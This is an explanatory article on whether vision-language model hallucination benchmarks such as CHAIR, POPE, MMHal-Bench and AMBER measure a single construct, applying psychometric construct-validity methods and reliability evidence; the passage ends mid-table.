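# Do hallucination benchmarks for vision-language models measure a single construct?

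## How do the three kinds of hallucination benchmark score a model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text. For example, it can caption a photograph or answer a question about it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the typical VLM into a visual encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors; a language model, which processes and generates text; and a fusion mechanism, which lets the language model use the visual vectors as it generates text.

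Vision-language models (VLMs) sometimes describe things that are not in the image, an error known as hallucination. Researchers have built many benchmarks to measure it since 2018, and most use one of three formats. Caption-based metrics count the objects in a model's free description that are not in the image. In yes/no probing, the model answers questions about single objects, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" In judge-scored tests, a second AI model grades free answers. Papers on VLMs often quote scores from more than one format together, as though they all measured the same underlying property. Psychologists call such an unobserved property a construct, and they do not assume that two tests measure the same construct just because the tests share a name.

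### Object, attribute and relation errors

In their survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort hallucinations into three types. An object hallucination mentions something that is not in the image, such as the benches and fence in their example. An attribute hallucination describes a real object incorrectly, such as calling blossoms pink when they are another color. A relation hallucination gets the objects and their attributes right but misstates how they are related, such as saying that the people in the picture are standing around a woman and watching her when they are not. All three are kinds of fabrication, in which a model asserts content that the image does not support.

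The borders between the types vary between surveys. Bai and colleagues class counting errors as attribute errors. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, class the number of objects as object-level information and put relations in a separate scene-level class. If a caption mentions three dogs and the picture shows two, the first survey's scheme makes this an attribute error and the second's makes it an object error. Chen and colleagues also treat errors of world knowledge separately, such as when a model mistakes the Louvre for the pyramids of Egypt. The benchmarks below test almost exclusively whether the text matches the picture.

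A description can also fail by leaving things out. Bai and colleagues report that research on object hallucination mostly sets omissions aside, on the grounds that people mind them less. In one video description challenge, human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. But *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which visually impaired people who read automatic captions differed over whether they wanted correctness or coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. Coverage matters for scoring because a model can avoid naming wrong objects by naming fewer objects.

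### CHAIR: wrong objects in a caption

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the oldest of these metrics. It uses images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined and labeled objects from 80 categories.

To score a caption, a script first converts it into a list of object categories. It splits the caption into words, makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" becomes "person." It handles two-word compounds separately, since otherwise every "hot dog" would add a dog to the list. It drops words that match none of the 80 categories, so an invented lamp or waterfall doesn't affect the score.

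The script then needs a list of the objects in the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues combine two sources, the COCO object labels and the objects that people mention in COCO's captions. Each source has gaps. COCO has a label for "dining table" but none for coffee tables or side tables, which people simply call tables. The captions leave out much of what is visible. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the measured hallucination rate went up, and they judged the extra "hallucinations" to be errors of the metric.

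Any category that appears in the caption and not in the combined list counts as a hallucinated object. Two scores follow:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower is better for both scores. In the 2018 paper's opening example, a captioning model describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned (person, phone, bench) is wrong, so CHAIRi is 1/3, and the caption as a whole counts as hallucinated. For a set of captions, CHAIRi divides the total number of hallucinated objects by the total number of objects mentioned. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) therefore interprets it as the probability that a generated object is a hallucination.

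In 2018, captioning systems typically wrote a single short sentence, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions on the main COCO test set contained a hallucinated object. *SDCD* (Xia, Wang and Li, 2026) follows what is now the usual protocol, which uses 500 images from the COCO validation set, the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail," and a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same prompt and limit. The formula for CHAIRs has not changed, but the captions have grown from a sentence to a paragraph. CHAIRs counts a caption as hallucinated if it contains even one wrong object, regardless of length, so values from 2018 and 2026 are hardly comparable.

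Neither formula penalizes a model for leaving out image content, so some papers also report coverage, usually called recall, alongside CHAIR. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) states that a model should not lower its hallucination score by missing what is in the image.

### POPE: yes or no

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found CHAIR too sensitive to prompt wording and caption length, and too dependent on hand-written matching rules. The paper proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" A simple text match then looks for "yes" or "no" in the model's reply.

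The original set uses 500 COCO validation images with more than three annotated objects each. Every image gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The present objects come from the annotations. For the absent ones Li and colleagues made three versions of the test:

- In the random version, they draw the absent objects at random.
- In the popular version, they take the objects that are most frequent in the dataset as a whole and missing from this image.
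- In the adversarial version, they rank objects by how often they occur together with the objects in the image, and take the top-ranked ones that are missing. A desk with a keyboard and a mouse but no laptop would probably draw a question about a laptop.

The last two versions build on Li and colleagues' finding, in the same paper, that around half of the objects four early VLMs hallucinated in captions belonged to the ten most frequent COCO categories. Each version has 3,000 questions. Later work often uses an extended set, which *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes as having 27,000 questions in total, with images added from two visual question-answering datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA.

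Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The yes rate is the share that it answers "yes"; a model with no errors would have a yes rate of exactly 50%, because half the objects are present. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main score. It combines precision (of the model's "yes" answers, how many are right) with recall (of the objects present, how many got a "yes"):

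$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 counts "yes" as the positive answer, so a model that answers "yes" to everything still gets an F1 of 66.7%, from a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. MultiModal-GPT, an early open model, had a yes rate of 100% in the popular and adversarial versions and received exactly this F1. The choice of absent objects also affects the scores. The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the paper, fell from 88.7% in the random version to 81.4% in the popular and 74.4% in the adversarial one, while its yes rate rose from 55% to 69%.

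POPE covers the existence of objects and nothing else. A model that gets every color and position wrong can still have a perfect score.

### MMHal-Bench: a grade from another model

Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced MMHal-Bench in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) because they wanted questions closer to ordinary use. They had also noticed that models' yes/no results sometimes disagree with the detailed descriptions they write. The benchmark has 96 image-question pairs covering twelve object topics and eight types of question: attributes, absent objects, comparison, counting, spatial relations, environment, whole-image description, and a remainder that includes reading text.

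One attribute question is about the color of a fire hydrant's cap. The cap is yellow, but LLaVA, an early open VLM, answered red. A relation question is about the position of a yellow boat relative to a white yacht. In an absent-object question, the user asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, but there is no jam. This wording assumes there is jam, so a good answer has to contradict the user, which isn't necessary with POPE's neutral "Is there..." questions.

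Sun and colleagues designed and filtered the questions to make the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate. That model came last in their comparison, averaging 1.11 out of 6, partly because of this selection. Improvements over it therefore look larger than they would on questions chosen without regard to its mistakes.

The judge is GPT-4, through an interface that at the time accepted only text. It never receives the image. Its prompt contains a list of object names from the image's annotations, the question, a human-written reference answer and the response under test, after five worked examples of judging. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then picks a rating:

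| Rating | How informative | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | very, with good analysis or reasoning | no |
| 5 | very | no |
| 4 | somewhat | no |
| 3 | not | no |
| 2 | very | yes |
| 1 | somewhat | yes |
| 0 | not | yes |

This scoring gives two figures, the average rating and the hallucination rate, which is the share of responses with a hallucination. One can change without the other because the average also rewards informativeness. When Sun and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on human preferences, its average rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and its hallucination rate went from 0.55 to 0.57. On 96 questions, the change in hallucination rate amounts to about two answers, so the rate is best read as unchanged.

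Sun and colleagues concede that short or evasive responses can score well. If GPT-4 applies the scale exactly as written, a model that always gives an uninformative reply with no hallucination would average 3.0, higher than any model in their comparison, the best of which averaged 2.53.

### AMBER: captions and yes/no questions together

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the first two formats in one benchmark and doesn't use an AI judge. Its 1,004 images are newly annotated for 337 kinds of object, including background items such as floors.

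In the caption part of AMBER, the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." Software extracts the nouns from each response and computes four numbers. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. Cover is the share of objects in the image that the response mentions. Hal records whether the response contains any hallucinated object. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of absent things a model is likely to imagine. AMBER averages each number over responses, so its CHAIR is a mean of per-caption values, whereas the original CHAIRi pools the objects from all captions before computing the share.

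AMBER's yes/no part has 14,216 questions on existence, attributes (state, number and action) and relations. The relation questions concern only whether two objects are in direct contact. The existence questions are all about absent objects, so the right answer is always "no." AMBER also treats "no" as the positive class when computing precision, recall and F1, whereas POPE treats "yes" as the positive class. A model's F1 can therefore differ greatly between the two benchmarks. mPLUG-Owl, an early open model that answers "yes" to nearly everything, had an F1 of about 67 to 68 on the three versions of POPE, but 18.9 on AMBER's yes/no part and 17.2 on the existence questions alone.

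A single AMBER Score merges the two parts:

$$\text{AMBER Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{CHAIR} + F1)$$

An average like this makes most sense if its two halves measure the same thing, or at least things that can be traded off against each other. In practice, the yes/no half determined the ranking of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4V and eight open ones. Their F1 scores on the yes/no questions ranged from 18.9 to 87.4, while CHAIR ranged only from 4.6 to 21.6, and the models rank in the same order by AMBER Score as by F1.

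### One image through the formats

To see how the benchmarks differ, suppose a photograph shows a person, a dog and a frisbee, but no car or bench. A VLM describes it as "A person throws a frisbee to a dog, with a parked car and a bench behind them."

The caption mentions five COCO objects, two of them wrong, so CHAIRi is 2/5. The caption counts as hallucinated for CHAIRs. Coverage is 3/3.

The same model then answers six POPE questions. Three are about objects in the image (the person, the dog and the frisbee), and three are about objects that are not (a car, a bench and a chair). The real POPE would require at least one more object in the image, but that doesn't affect this example. The model gets all six right, including "no" for the car and the bench, so its accuracy and F1 are both 100% and its yes rate is 50%.

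If the model had instead written "A person with a dog," CHAIRi would be 0/2, a perfect score, and coverage would drop to 2/3. The table compares the two captions on the assumption that the MMHal-Bench judge notices the car and the bench, and that the model answers AMBER's yes/no questions without error.

| Score | Long caption | Short caption |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi (lower is better) | 2/5 | 0 |
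| Hallucinated caption for CHAIRs | yes | no |
| Coverage | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| POPE accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench rating | 0 to 2 | 3 or more |
| AMBER Score | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Both columns describe the same model, which can correctly answer that there is no car when asked and may still mention one in a description. POPE measures the first behavior and CHAIR the second, and both are accurate about what they count. The short caption gets the best possible AMBER Score although it omits the frisbee, because the formula doesn't include Cover. Early reports differ on how often real VLMs' answers contradict their descriptions. Sun and colleagues mention disagreements, while Li and colleagues found few in the two models they checked.

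Even the two versions of CHAIR give different scores here. If the whole test set were two such images with these two captions, the pooled CHAIRi would be 2/7, or about 0.29, and AMBER's average of per-caption values would be 0.20.

Some of the formats would miss other errors. If the long caption had called a blue frisbee red, the CHAIR and POPE scores would not change. The MMHal-Bench judge could catch the mistake only if the human reference answer gave the color. AMBER could catch it only with a yes/no question about the frisbee, since its caption part scores only objects.

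### How recent papers report the scores

Papers on mitigation, meaning methods to reduce hallucination, tend to overlook these differences, most plainly when they use a single score to represent hallucination as a whole. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy on POPE's popular version as a reduction in object hallucinations. In one experiment, the model is first trained on about 160,000 yes/no questions in POPE's own format, so part of any gain could come from practice with the format. A second experiment provides better evidence because the model trains only on data for locating objects from descriptions. The new training method still raised POPE accuracy, while standard training lowered it. However, both experiments measure the gain in yes/no answers.

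*Generate, but Verify* (2025) reports results on POPE and on the hallucination subset of MME, a broad VLM benchmark. The MME subset tests existence, count, position and color, which widens the range of errors covered, but it adds little variety of format because most of its questions are also yes-or-no.

Other papers use benchmarks of more than one format. Xia and colleagues propose a form of contrastive decoding that runs the model on both the image and a scrambled copy, then subtracts part of the copy's token scores from the original's. They report POPE, MME and CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, all open models with about seven billion parameters, and conclude that the method "significantly mitigates hallucinations across multiple benchmarks."

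*RVSD* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest set of benchmarks: POPE, the MME subset, CHAIR and both parts of AMBER. It tests the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL. It also uses a judge-scored test, MM-Vet, but to check general ability. The method changes which parts of the image the model attends to as it generates text. On LLaVA-1.5, average POPE accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.2%, CHAIRs fell from 52.8% to 38.4%, and the AMBER Score rose from 79.5 to 84.8. The paper describes such results as state-of-the-art performance in mitigating visual hallucinations.

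The paper also reports coverage and caption length. When mitigation lowered CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5, coverage fell only slightly, from 77.3% to 74.4%. Coverage and length also help explain why Qwen-VL's CHAIRs before mitigation was only 2.8%, against 52.8% for LLaVA-1.5. Qwen-VL's captions had an average length of 5.3, against 93.4 for LLaVA-1.5, and named only 31.0% of the objects in the images, so its low CHAIRs is weak evidence that it rarely hallucinates.

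## What evidence would show that they measure one thing?

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. A questionnaire may be meant to measure proneness to anxiety, but nobody can observe that proneness directly to check the questionnaire. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of the problem. Roughly, a test has construct validity to the extent that the construct accounts for the differences in scores. Testers can't observe this, so they work out what else the scores should be related to if their interpretation is right, and then check for those relationships.

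Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that generates such predictions a nomological network.

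A network for fabrication might predict that a VLM that fabricates more will name more absent objects in captions, say "yes" to more questions about absent objects, and receive more hallucination verdicts from a judge. Blurring the images should increase all three. If a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and one failure isn't enough to tell which. Cronbach and Meehl add that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. POPE could therefore support valid inferences about a model's answers but not about its captions.

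### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this program into a table of correlations. They argue that every test score reflects both a trait and a method. A POPE score depends on whether the model recognizes objects and on how readily it answers "yes." The influence of that readiness on the score is a method effect, which can make two tests in the same format correlate even if their traits are unrelated.

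To separate the two influences, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every score with every other. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant validity is a measure's independence from traits it should not capture. Campbell and Fiske state four criteria, the first for convergent validity and the rest for discriminant validity:

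1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate reliably above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of these correlations should be higher than the correlations that either score has with a different trait under the other method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits under the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships to one another whichever methods the researchers use.

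Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second criterion, even though it seems obvious. Most tests probably failed the third. In one of their examples, from 1934, classmates rated schoolchildren on several traits, and the children also took a word-association test for the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated .13.

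The methods should also differ as much as possible. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between very different ways. POPE and the MME hallucination subset both consist mainly of yes/no questions, so a high correlation between them would be closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

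### An invented matrix, passing and failing

Suppose researchers test 30 unrelated VLMs on two traits, fabrication (F) and coverage (C), with three methods. From captions, they compute CHAIRi (F) and the share of real objects named (C). From yes/no questions, they compute the share of "yes" answers for absent objects (F) and for present objects (C). A judge grades a third set of answers separately for how much they invent (F) and how much of the image content they include (C). Higher numbers mean more fabrication or more coverage.

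In the first version of the results, reliabilities are in parentheses and correlations for the same trait across methods are in bold.

| | F caption | C caption | F yes/no | C yes/no | F judge | C judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F caption | (.90) | | | | | |
| C caption | .30 | (.92) | | | | |
| F yes/no | **.65** | .18 | (.88) | | | |
| C yes/no | .15 | **.62** | .35 | (.90) | | |
| F judge | **.60** | .14 | **.58** | .16 | (.80) | |
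| C judge | .12 | **.66** | .10 | **.55** | .25 | (.82) |

With 30 models, a correlation has to reach about .36 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. All six bold values do, so the scores meet the first criterion. They meet the second because no correlation between different traits under different methods is above .18. They meet the third because fabrication and coverage correlate at most .35 within a format, less than any bold value. The fourth criterion tests little here because two traits have only one relationship, which is weakly positive throughout. Adding a third trait, such as accuracy about colors, would make it a stronger test.

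A mild method effect remains, since fabrication and coverage correlate at .25 to .35 within a format but only .10 to .18 across formats.

Now suppose that the same study had come out differently:

| | F caption | C caption | F yes/no | C yes/no | F judge | C judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F caption | (.90) | | | | | |
| C caption | .70 | (.92) | | | | |
| F yes/no | **.20** | .28 | (.88) | | | |
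| C yes/no | .22 | **.30** | .75 | (.90) | | |
| F judge | **.35** | .38 | **.15** | .20 | (.80) | |
| C judge | .30 | **.40** | .18 | **.25** | .68 | (.82) |

Only one bold value, for coverage, now reaches .36. Fabrication fails the second criterion in every pair of formats. For instance, fabrication in captions correlates .20 with fabrication in yes/no answers, but .22 with coverage in yes/no answers. Coverage passes that criterion by a few hundredths. Both traits fail the third criterion badly, because the highest correlations in the table, .68 to .75, are all between different traits in the same format.

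Response habits could produce this pattern. A model that writes long captions names more real objects and more absent ones, and a model that tends to answer "yes" to questions about whether an object is present accepts more of both. Each habit raises the fabrication and coverage scores together in its own format but has little effect on scores in other formats.

A researcher who had only the fabrication scores would see three low correlations and could not tell why they were low. The coverage scores are needed to detect the method effect. Even so, when methods don't converge, Campbell and Fiske allow that no method may measure the trait adequately, that one of them may measure something else, or that the trait may not be a single thing.

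### How unreliable scores lower a correlation

Low reliability can also produce a low correlation. If a benchmark would rank the same models differently on a fresh set of images, its scores can't agree closely with anything. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the usual formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

$$r_{xy} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

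Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between two tests, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation their error-free scores would have, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't be more than 1, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the reliabilities. The formula assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent. In a small sample, the observed correlation can exceed this limit by chance.

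In the failing matrix, the yes/no and judge scores for fabrication have reliabilities of .88 and .80, which put the ceiling on their correlation at about .84. Dividing the observed correlation of .15 by .84 gives a corrected correlation of .18, so unreliability explains little of the low correlation. If the judge's reliability had been only .30, the ceiling would be .51, and an observed correlation of .45, which looks mediocre, would correct to about .88.

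The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings from static and moving images, found an observed correlation of .70, which corrects to .96 with one reliability estimate and .83 with another. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a small simulation in which the true correlation was .80 but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker relays the advice that a corrected correlation helps to show whether measurement error explains a low value, but is unsuited to significance tests and no substitute for precise measurement.

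Shared errors have the opposite effect. CHAIR and coverage usually come from the same captions, so an unusual batch affects both scores. Campbell and Fiske note that such errors raise correlations within a method, which makes the third criterion harder to meet.

### What a factor model adds

Reading the matrix by eye gives a verdict on each criterion but no estimate of how much of a score is trait and how much is method. A factor model supplies one. In the basic version that Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out, each observed score is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus error. For the matrix above, the score for trait $t$ under method $m$ would be

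$$x_{tm} = \lambda_{tm}T_t + \gamma_{tm}M_m + e_{tm}$$

where $T_t$ is a trait factor, such as fabrication, $M_m$ is a method factor, such as whatever is peculiar to yes/no questions, and $e_{tm}$ is what remains. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are called loadings. If CHAIRi had a loading of .7 on fabrication and .5 on the caption method, and the two factors were independent, then 49% of its variance would come from fabrication, 25% from the method and 26% from neither.

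In practice, attempts to fit the model often fail. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe the version with correlated traits and correlated methods as a gold standard conceptually but not empirically. The software frequently finds no solution or returns impossible values, such as negative error variances, even on data simulated to fit the model. More restricted versions are more stable, but experts disagree about which to use.

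The invented study would be too small to fit the full model. The model has 16 unknowns (twelve loadings, one correlation between traits and three between methods), but six scores yield only 15 correlations. Adding a third trait would give 36 correlations and 24 unknowns.

Such a study would also need many more VLMs, because each model contributes only one row of data. Kearns reviews two earlier attempts with language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had 29 language models, and they attributed their factor model's poor fit, which was worse than social scientists normally accept, to the small sample. Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

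Redundancy among the models tested matters as much as their number. Checkpoints of one model family share most of their training and often their visual encoder, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Twenty variants of LLaVA-1.5 and twenty of Qwen-VL might form two tight clumps on a scatter plot, and a correlation across all forty would mostly reflect the difference between the two families. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, test 53 language models from 31 families and handle this problem by resampling whole families when they compute confidence intervals. Testing only models of similar quality is a separate problem, because a narrow range of scores lowers both reliabilities and correlations.

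Even a large and varied sample of AI models is unlike a sample of people. Kearns points out that developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, that the population of models changes quickly, and that size affects performance on most tasks. Burnell and colleagues found that one factor correlated .70 with the logarithm of parameter count. A "fabrication factor" from a mixed set of VLMs could likewise mostly reflect model size, so an analysis should include size as a separate variable.

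### Three possible answers and what they predict

If the formats all measure fabrication, each with its own errors, their scores should correlate substantially, and more strongly with each other than with coverage, yes rate or general ability. If the errors are purely random, correcting for unreliability should bring the correlations between formats close to 1. Method effects would keep them lower, but an average over several formats should still measure fabrication better than any single format, because effects peculiar to one format partly cancel out. A change that makes a model fabricate less should improve its scores in every format, apart from noise.

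Alternatively, the formats may measure several related constructs. Naming absent objects unprompted and accepting them when asked could be two weaknesses that often occur together. Corrected correlations between caption and yes/no scores would then stay well below 1 no matter how many images researchers used. A training method could also fix one weakness without affecting the other, and this would not mean that either benchmark was wrong.

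Strong method effects would also keep these correlations low. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could expand the matrix by measuring each proposed construct in two ways. They could measure unprompted fabrication with CHAIR and with human grading of separate descriptions, and recognition with yes/no and with multiple-choice questions. If there are two constructs, the two description scores should agree closely, as should the two recognition scores, and correlations between description and recognition scores should be lower.

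What counts as a method depends partly on the researcher's purpose. Campbell and Fiske observe that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. A study of sycophancy, for example, might set out to measure a VLM's readiness to say "yes". Marsh and colleagues give an example from 18,047 eighth-grade students, whose confidence in mathematics correlated .51 with their confidence in physics and .35 with their extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The .51 supports convergent validity if the researcher is studying confidence across subjects, but it counts against discriminant validity if the researcher is studying attitudes to mathematics as a unit, because it exceeds the .35.

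Finally, hallucination may be a composite index. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors give to newborns by adding up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. Treating hallucination as a composite likewise implies nothing about how its parts correlate, so low correlations can't refute it. Defenders of a composite score have to show instead that its parts cover the errors that matter, that the weights are sensible, and that the total predicts something of interest, such as how often users are misled.

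If hallucination is a composite of yes/no accuracy and caption accuracy, a better POPE score shows improvement in only one component, and a paper can't draw conclusions about the total without measuring the other. The total also depends on how the components are weighted. In the AMBER Score, a ten-point rise in F1 exactly offsets a ten-point rise in CHAIR, and the correlation between the two can't show whether they should have equal weight.

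### Agreement about models and agreement about gains

So far the comparison has been between different models. Papers on mitigation make a different kind of claim, that one model hallucinates less after a change than before it. Two benchmarks can agree on the first kind of comparison and disagree on the second. In this invented example, three models each receive the same mitigation method:

| Model | CHAIRi before and after | POPE accuracy before and after |
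|---|---|---|
| A | 20% → 14% | 75% → 75% |
| B | 14% → 11% | 82% → 83% |
| C | 8% → 7% | 89% → 92% |

CHAIRi and POPE both rank C first and A last, before and after the method is applied. But the method helped A most by CHAIRi, while by POPE it helped C most and did not help A.

Models differ in size, training data and visual encoder, all of which may affect every score together. A decoding method changes only how the model picks tokens, and it may change something that affects scores in only one format, such as caption length. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching in schools. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of it. Likewise, when a mitigation method raises scores on one benchmark, we can check whether scores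 in other formats also improve.

Evidence about gains therefore requires a separate matrix, in which each row is a mitigation method applied to a model and each entry is the change in a score. By the same Campbell and Fiske criteria, gains in fabrication scores should correlate across formats, and more strongly with each other than with changes in coverage or yes rate.

Gains are also harder to measure than levels, because a difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the scores before and after have the same variance and the same reliability $r_{xx}$, correlate $r_{12}$ with each other, and have independent errors, the reliability of the gain is

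$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{r_{xx} - r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}}$$

With $r_{xx}$ at .95 and $r_{12}$ at .90, this comes to .50. The gains on two benchmarks with these values could correlate at .50 at most, even if the benchmarks measured exactly the same thing. Most papers use the same images before and after, which cancels some of the errors and raises this figure.

A large average gain doesn't solve the problem either. *The reliability paradox* describes a similar problem in psychology, where "robust cognitive tasks do not produce reliable individual differences." Similarly, a mitigation method could lower CHAIR scores for every model in a study even if the differences between the models' gains were mostly noise.

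### How often researchers run these tests

Benchmark papers rarely report such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, including some with images, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, even counting quite modest evidence such as the use of real-world tasks. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena. A convergent test requires such a comparison, so at most about that share could have run one. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the benchmarks, 61.2% defined their subject as a composite and 36.5% as a single whole, so the choice between an index and a single construct also arises for many benchmarks that don't measure hallucination.

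Desai and colleagues write that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through construct validation, so a new benchmark has no established one to check its results against. They instead compared whole groups of benchmarks, using 56 tests of capability and safety, none of them for hallucination in VLMs. On a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether two benchmarks rank models more similarly when they share a concept or when they share a scoring format. Both made rankings more similar, but the coefficient for format was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When they defined format only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

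Some individual benchmarks also did poorly. Model rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which may explain part of the agreement between benchmarks. Their result on judges is the most relevant here because some hallucination benchmarks also use an AI judge and others don't. A judge-scored test could disagree with CHAIR and POPE for that reason alone, even if all three were meant to measure the same construct.

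## How dependable is each benchmark on its own?

A low correlation between two benchmarks is hard to interpret until we know how reliable each one is. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated the reliability of six benchmarks by running them on 20 checkpoints (released versions) of nine early open VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. The benchmarks were POPE, the two parts of AMBER (counted separately), MMHal-Bench, GAVIE and OpenCHAIR, which extends CHAIR beyond COCO's 80 categories. GPT-4o judged the responses for MMHal-Bench and GAVIE.

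For the repeat test, Yan and colleagues ran each benchmark twice with different random seeds and correlated the two sets of model scores. For the reworded test, they rewrote the prompts, ran the benchmark again and correlated the new scores with the originals. They also checked a sample of items for wrong or unclear reference answers, and compared the automatic scores with human ratings.

| Benchmark | Format | Repeated | Reworded |
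|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| AMBER, yes/no part | yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| AMBER, caption part | caption | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| OpenCHAIR | caption | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| MMHal-Bench | judge | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GAVIE | judge | 0.91 | 0.91 |

### Repeating a test without changing it

All six benchmarks have a repeat reliability of 0.88 or higher. The two judge-scored tests have the lowest reliability, which Yan and colleagues attribute mainly to randomness added by the judge. At 0.88, the typical error in one model's score is about a third of the standard deviation of scores across models. With an error that size, a benchmark can separate good models from bad ones but often can't rank models of similar quality. On GAVIE, three of the top five models in one run were not in the top five in the other.

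For MMHal-Bench and GAVIE, rewording the questions lowered the correlation between scores no more than repeating the same test did. Noise between repeated tests therefore seems to explain all of the disagreement between the two wordings.

A repeat test uses the same images both times, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold for other images. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on this for a caption-based metric. In this benchmark, a VLM describes an image in detail. Language models then classify, for each object category, whether the description implies that the object is present. The main score combines precision and coverage, with more weight on precision.

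Kaul and colleagues scored eleven VLMs on COCO and on Objects365, a photo collection with more categories. They found a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, but only after excluding one model as an outlier. With all eleven models, their published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.70. LLaVA-1.5 moved the most, from ninth place on COCO to second on Objects365. Much of the research on reducing hallucination tests this model on COCO images.

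### Turning the yes/no questions around

POPE's reliability fell from almost 1 to 0.36 when Yan and colleagues reworded its questions as negatives, which switched each correct answer between "yes" and "no". A model that answers from the image should switch its answers too, so its yes rates on the two versions should add up to about 100%. The table shows how far some of the models were from that total.

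| Model | Accuracy, original | Yes rate, original | Accuracy, negated | Yes rate, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.7% | 43.9% | 80.2% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.5% | 47.8% | 56.9% | 43.9% |
| Otter | 66.1% | 75.9% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8% | 88.3% | 46.3% | 81.8% |
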